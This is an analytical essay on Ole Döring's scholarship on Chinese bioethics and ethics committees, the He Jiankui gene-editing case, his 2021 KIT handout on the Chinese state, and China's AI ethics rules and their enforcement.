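BIONET let Döring and his colleagues study these committees together with the people who sat on them. Chinese and European researchers met in several Chinese cities for workshops, each on one area of research. BIONET's *Ethical governance of reproductive and stem cell research and stem cell banks*, for example, reports on a three-day workshop in Shanghai in October 2007. A Chinese-German research institute hosted it in cooperation with the city's medical ethics association.

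In the 2013 article that came out of the project, Döring and his co-authors, who included Lu Guangxiu, divided a national system of ethical governance into four spheres: deliberation, regulation, oversight and interaction. For example, a country debates embryo research, passes a rule and has a committee apply it, and then a researcher asks a woman for her embryos. A failure in any one sphere can undo the others, and Döring had been describing cases of this since 2002.

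The article identifies three problems in research partnerships between continents. Partners may not know whose regulations apply. Ethics committees and scientists often lack the capacity to review the work. The relationship between researchers and the people they study, already complicated within one country, becomes harder when several nationalities are involved. The last two problems would remain even if China and Europe had identical laws.

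British evidence from the same years supports the concern about committees. According to the *CURE committee report* (2021), which Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC) first issued in 2009, British committees had to include members independent of the research team, while Chinese ones did not. Most members of the Chinese committees were professionals from the institution itself, and its director or a senior researcher was often the chair.

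The government was trying to improve this. The health ministry issued national rules on ethics review in 2007. According to the bioethicist Qiu Renzong, the ministry and provincial authorities were monitoring existing committees, and Chinese and American universities had been training their members since 2004. Revised rules in 2016 made individual researchers, committee chairs and institutions liable for violations. However, the health authority could supervise only medical institutions, while universities and research institutes came under the science ministry.

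### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Chen, Ma and colleagues point out in *Making sense of it all* (2021) that doctors can already prevent infection by washing the father's sperm before fertilisation, and that He's team did this. The consent form called the project "AIDS Vaccine Research".

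Official investigators found that He had used forged ethics review papers to recruit eight couples. People with HIV may not use assisted reproduction in China, so his team had others take the blood tests in their place. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally.

The He Jiankui case fits Döring's account of enforcement better than his account of moral limits. The stem cell guidelines Döring had translated in 2004 already ruled out implanting a modified embryo, but Chen and colleagues note that they were not legally binding. He Jiankui also had paperwork for ethics review, but he had forged it. A system that relies on each institution to check its own people is easy to fool with forged documents.

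Döring had also written in 2004 that the taboo on implanting altered embryos was already regulating practice, but this was too hopeful. *People's Daily Online* first celebrated the births as a historic breakthrough, and deleted the article when the criticism began. Chinese scientific societies did condemn He Jiankui, so the taboo was real, but it didn't stop an ambitious man with government support and stakes in at least seven biotechnology companies. Chen and colleagues blame both He and a permissive climate, and add that he had told several foreign scientists about his plans.

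### Ethics review since 2019, and its extension to AI

The state now moved faster than it had after any of the scandals Döring studied. In 2019 China's leadership approved a plan for a national science and technology ethics committee. Zou, Li and Tao report in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (2025) that amendments to the Civil Code and the Criminal Law now prohibit implanting gene-edited embryos in humans or animals, which makes Döring's "Rubicon" legally binding. But Zou and colleagues also find that several agencies have overlapping responsibilities, and that patients and the public have little part in making the rules.

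Rules issued in February 2023 on research involving humans cover universities and research institutes as well as hospitals, which closes the gap left in 2016. Later that year the science ministry and nine other bodies issued the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, which took effect on a trial basis on 1 December 2023 and extend ethics review to AI. Organisations working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if their research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation.

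For the most sensitive projects, outside experts must review the committee's decision. These projects include research that alters the genes of human embryos and two kinds of AI: algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or steer social consciousness, and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. In August 2025 the industry ministry published separate draft ethics measures for AI and asked for comments. Döring's biotechnology studies do not discuss the extension to AI, which was the Chinese government's decision.

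## What does Döring say about AI, the Chinese state and German views of China?

No extended treatment of AI by Döring has turned up in German, English or Chinese. In the directory entry *Ole Döring, Prof. Dr*, he lists technology and ethics among his fields, but not AI. The closest he comes is *KIT und China* (Döring 2021), a 32-page handout for students and scientists at Karlsruhe who are thinking of working with Chinese partners. It mentions AI twice in passing.

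The first mention of AI comes in a discussion of Germany's trade with China. Döring writes that health and mobility are industries that drive this trade, and that both draw their innovative strength from "Industry 4.0" (the German term for digitally networked manufacturing), which relies more and more on AI. In the second, he quotes Tongji University in Shanghai, which told him it was taking on new commitments with KIT in AI and "green development". Neither mention expresses a view on how anyone should build or govern AI.

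Döring also includes "governance and security technology" in his list of drivers. He writes that in China such technology often goes straight into the modernisation of public administration and quickly affects the whole system. By 2021 China's security technology included facial recognition cameras, but Döring doesn't say which technologies he means or whether the speed worries him.

Döring could have written more about AI, because colleagues close to him were working on it. KIT's *KI und interkulturelle Robotik* (2020) announced an online conference with Tongji on AI and "intercultural robotics" for 30 November and 1 December 2020. The ITZ, the Karlsruhe institute where Döring teaches, was one of the partners. The programme includes talks by Jingwei Wu of Beijing on algorithms and news platforms, and by Christian Wadephul of Karlsruhe on whether human and animal metaphors for AI are an avoidable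 misunderstanding or a necessary evil. No contribution by Döring has turned up.

The handout contains Döring's fullest recent account of the Chinese state that is publicly available. He wrote it to encourage exchange, and says in a footnote that he is a scholar but has allowed himself to generalise and abbreviate here. He quotes exchange students throughout, none of whom reports a bad experience.

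### The Party and the common good

Döring says today's China has almost nothing in common with East Germany and the Soviet Union, which Germans associate with communism. He considers the phase of "class struggle" to have ended in 2001, when the Communist Party officially opened to owners of large private companies. He says the Party sees itself as *gemeinnützig*, a word Germans use for charities and other bodies that serve the public good. In his account, a European party brings together the interests of one part of society, while the Chinese Party wants to organise all of society's forces and demands active discipline from its members.

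This describes a self-image, and Döring mostly presents it as one. He also quotes the Party's motto that it leads everything, including the army, society and education, and accepts that its influence is growing in all of them. But sometimes he makes such claims in his own voice, writing that people in China think long-term, with a "natural closeness" to sustainability, and that responsibility and justice are therefore high priorities. It is hard to tell whether he has observed this or is repeating what the Party would like to be true.

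He is more useful on how the Party works inside an institution. Alongside its ordinary management, every workplace has a political side that makes sure general standards, from occupational health to staff training, meet the law. Döring warns foreigners, who mostly see this political side as ritual, that it is where they meet power. At a university, the Party secretary chairs the Party committee, which is the most important decision-making body. The state still strictly controls the essential powers, appoints presidents and secretaries, and shapes the curriculum politically.

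Döring thinks that having both a president and a Party secretary can provide checks and balances, though he concedes that much depends on how the two get along. His own description makes this hard to believe, because if the secretary chairs the committee that makes the decisions, the president can advise and delay but probably can't block much. In his work on biotechnology, Döring had complained that Chinese experts wrote and applied their own rules without independent oversight. A Party secretary is independent of the scientists, but no one in the university can oversee the Party independently.

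The handout's most important claim is about standards. Döring writes that German universities care about transparency, formal standards, legal certainty and measurable results. Chinese universities, he says, increasingly apply the same criteria in practice but rank them below social goods and political aims. He sees this as an additional source of quality assurance and traces the idea behind it to *zhengming*, the Confucian demand to make names right. Ideally, he says, the state's requirements settle conflicts in daily work, and the state improves those requirements by learning from practice.

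His description of the ranking seems right, and it is frank for a brochure. Calling the ranking quality assurance is more doubtful. Suppose a German and a Chinese team test a city's traffic cameras and find that the software often mistakes one person for another. Under formal standards, they publish the error rate. If political aims rank higher, the university's Party committee may decide that the city's project matters more than publishing, which would lower the quality of the research. The ranking can also produce good results. Döring gives the example of summer 2021, when the government severely restricted commercial tutoring, citing children's health. Many exhausted parents presumably agreed. But he reports the government's reasons without asking whether anyone in the tutoring industry could have contested them.

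### Data protection and the guard at the gate

Döring writes that China now has modern laws to protect citizens and their data. He says these laws reduce the general risks for German scientists to the usual level, and that any problems lie in how people understand the rules and organise their application. The timing explains some of his optimism. He cites a KIT guideline from October 2021, so he finished the handout around the time China's first comprehensive law on personal data took effect, on 1 November.

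Döring had been making this point about application since his work on stem cells and transplants. It is a good point, but it covers only cases in which someone fails to follow the law, such as a hospital that leaks patient records. A security agency that reads a researcher's messages may be applying the law correctly, since the data law lets state bodies process personal data without notice when giving notice would hinder their duties. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Better administration won't remove these risks for a visiting scientist, because they come from the rules themselves.

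The handout doesn't contain the words "censorship" or "surveillance". Döring recommends a smartphone with Chinese apps and a valid SIM card, because daily life hardly works without them, but he doesn't warn readers that China blocks Google's services and many foreign news sites. He comes closest to either subject in a passage about the guards at the gates of campuses and housing estates. Döring writes that a guard who asks a foreigner where she is going has the task of registering her so that he can supply information if needed, but doesn't specify to whom. He adds: "It is reassuring to imagine that this is in one's own interest." The sentence may be ironic, but the handout is for people who don't know China, and they would probably miss the irony.

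A more important omission for anyone working on AI is that Döring mentions neither export controls nor the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to China's arms industry. One member is the Nanjing University of Science and Technology, a partner he abbreviates as NJUST. Among the requests he quotes from it, the university would like to train doctoral students jointly with KIT and asks what support KIT offers for turning joint results into products for the Chinese market. A German engineer who works on image recognition would want to know about the university's ties to the arms industry before sharing her code.

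Some of this is due to the genre, since university brochures are not meant to alarm students. But it is still a change from his earlier writing. The publication list from Freie Universität Berlin includes a 2003 article on SARS, a respiratory disease that spread from southern China. In its subtitle, he says that China's handling of the disease exposed the country's political weak points. The 2021 handout mentions the coronavirus only as an obstacle to travel and planning. The harshest criticism of the Chinese state comes from a journalist he quotes, Yang Xifan of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. She says that Europeans now discuss "post-factual" politics, but many Chinese people have long known it at home as propaganda lies and cynicism.

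The handout is good evidence of how Döring wants Germans to approach China and fairly good evidence of how Chinese universities work. It is poor evidence of how the Chinese state treats its opponents, because he hardly writes about them.

### What Germans owe China, according to Döring

Döring thinks Germans misjudge China mainly because too few of them know it. Someone who doesn't know the language and culture misses many of the country's legislative processes and public debates. Journalists distort some new laws so badly, he writes, that German readers can't understand the laws or why so many Chinese people accept them. There are also too few experts to explain events there, so Germans notice changes late and then fall back on prejudice. He says visitors who talk directly with Chinese people find them politically alert, argumentative and looking for a way to a better future.

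Döring doesn't name a Chinese law that has been distorted, but Western coverage of "social credit" shows how this can happen. For years, newspapers wrongly reported that China was giving every citizen a single national score, calculated by computers, that decided who could board a plane. Some cities tried out points for residents, with little effect, and the best-known travel bans came from a court blacklist of people who had not obeyed judgments, usually orders to pay a debt. A German who believed the newspapers would have worried about a score that didn't exist, and might have overlooked the blacklist, which raises real questions about whether the penalties are proportionate and how people can appeal.

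The handout's evidence on German perceptions of China is mixed. Döring quotes a professor of German at Tongji who says that Chinese teachers and students know far more about Germany than Germans know about China, and who worries that German media are widening the gap. The professor is hardly neutral, but is probably right about who knows more. The same pattern appears in AI ethics, where Chinese scholars often refer to Western philosophers, while European and North American authors show little interest in Confucianism or Buddhism. Döring also points to several studies of mutual perception, including one from the telecoms company Huawei, which has an interest in how Germans see China.

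He also cites a Harvard study in which a comfortable majority of Chinese people viewed their government positively, and he reasonably asks where German scientists could find out why, if not in China. One possible reason is that incomes had risen enormously. Another is that people are careful about what they tell survey interviewers. A visiting scientist would face the same problem, though she may learn more in informal conversation.

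From this Döring concludes that Germany has a *Bringschuld*, a legal term for a debt that the debtor must deliver without waiting for the creditor to collect it. He credits the finding to the Federal Agency for Civic Education, but he cites an article in the agency's journal, where authors write under their own names. Meeting this obligation takes little effort at first, he says, since one only has to look closely and reflect on one's own position. In the long run he asks for much more. He calls the state of Chinese teaching in German schools shocking, and wants scientists to communicate as competently in Chinese as in English. Few German scientists will ever manage that, so a programme that depends on it would reach very few people.

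Part of the work is "unlearning", and Döring's example is the cliché that Chinese people think "synthetically" and Westerners "analytically". He argues that every judgement needs both analysis and synthesis, and that Germans also think in terms of relations and systems. This is his old argument against culturalism, put in a way an engineering student can use. But he doesn't apply it consistently. He quotes without comment NJUST's explanation that Confucian culture makes Chinese people speak indirectly while Greek philosophy makes Germans blunt. Much earlier in the handout, he also calls China so peculiar that comparisons are not much use, even though he is a professor of comparative studies.

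There is still a strong case for his approach. Döring learned much of what he knew about Chinese stem cell research in 2002 by talking with the researchers, who told him things that made their own field look bad. They would probably have been less open with someone who came to accuse them. In the winter term of 2019/20, 1,957 Chinese citizens were studying at KIT, by far the largest group from abroad, so the university also needs people who can work with them, whatever it thinks of their government. And a German who has seen how a Party committee works can criticise it more accurately than one who assumes China is like East Germany.

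The weakness of relying on trust is that a researcher who depends on invitations, visas and the goodwill of partners has reasons to keep some of her findings to herself. Döring notes a saying in German industry that anyone who spends more than five years in China can't find a job at home again. He takes this as a reason for returnees to explain their experience patiently to colleagues. He doesn't discuss people who stay silent at home so that they can go back to China.

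### Freedom as a guest

In Table.Media's March 2023 profile, Döring complained that hardly anyone in Germany is interested in philosophy, whereas people at every level of Chinese society hold it in high regard. He was campaigning for more Germans to come to China and experience "the freedoms that one has here in research, especially as a foreigner".

The last four words matter. Döring had explained in the handout that a stranger whom people regard as a "friend" enjoys, for a while, the least defined role in a society where everyone else has several. A German professor in Changsha who works on Confucius may well have more time and respect than he would in Berlin, with fewer people telling him what to do. His Chinese colleagues are in a different position. In 2013 officials told universities not to teach seven subjects, including press freedom, judicial independence and the Party's past mistakes,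 according to Chinese academics who made the instruction public. Döring's remark is believable as a report of his own experience, but it can't show that research in China is free, because that depends on how researchers who can't leave are treated.

### AI principles and what becomes of them

China has published many principles for AI. In June 2019 an expert committee set up by the science ministry issued eight, including harmony, fairness, respect for privacy, safety and shared responsibility. In September 2021 the committee added ethical norms, under which people should be able to refuse an AI service, withdraw from it at any time and stop the system. Neither text carries penalties. The government's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 added respect for national sovereignty, and since January 2026 the amended Cybersecurity Law has committed the state to improving ethical norms for AI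 and monitoring its risks.

Much of this wording could have come from the European Union. In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) compare the Chinese committee's principles with those of the EU's expert group on AI, and argue that principles which look alike may have different meanings and serve different goals. This challenges Döring's view that Chinese and European moral assumptions hardly differ. Privacy is a plausible example, since one person may mainly want protection from companies and another from the police. Döring could reply that both kinds of people live in both places, and that the places differ in which kind gets to write the law. That reply seems right, but it makes the political system more important than he allows in the handout.

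The binding rules are less ambiguous. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to uphold "core socialist values" in their systems' output, prevent discrimination and respect privacy. These rules follow the ranking Döring described for universities, in which technical and legal standards are real but subordinate to a political aim. His account of the state predicts the structure of these rules quite well, even though he wasn't writing about AI.

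The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a Berlin think tank, examined the same subject in the year of Döring's handout. Beijing had sanctioned the institute that March, so it had little goodwill from the Chinese government left to protect. In a footnote, Döring refers readers to a MERICS report on the Party. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* mainly finds a large gap between broad ethical principles for AI and the standards, laws and corporate rules that would put them into practice. It also finds real concern about ethics in China, alongside the use of AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling.

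Like Döring, MERICS rejects the idea that everything comes from the top, and says that local governments, companies, academics and the public also influence the outcome. Both see the problem as a gap between the rules and how they are applied. But Döring writes as if good will and experience would gradually close this gap, whereas MERICS describes surveillance that the state wants.

China has since filled part of the gap with law. Rules on facial recognition that took effect in June 2025 require companies to offer people another way to prove their identity, and ban facial recognition cameras in places such as hotel rooms and public toilets. Organisations may install the cameras in public spaces where public security requires it. The ministry in charge of the police is one of the two bodies that issued the rules.
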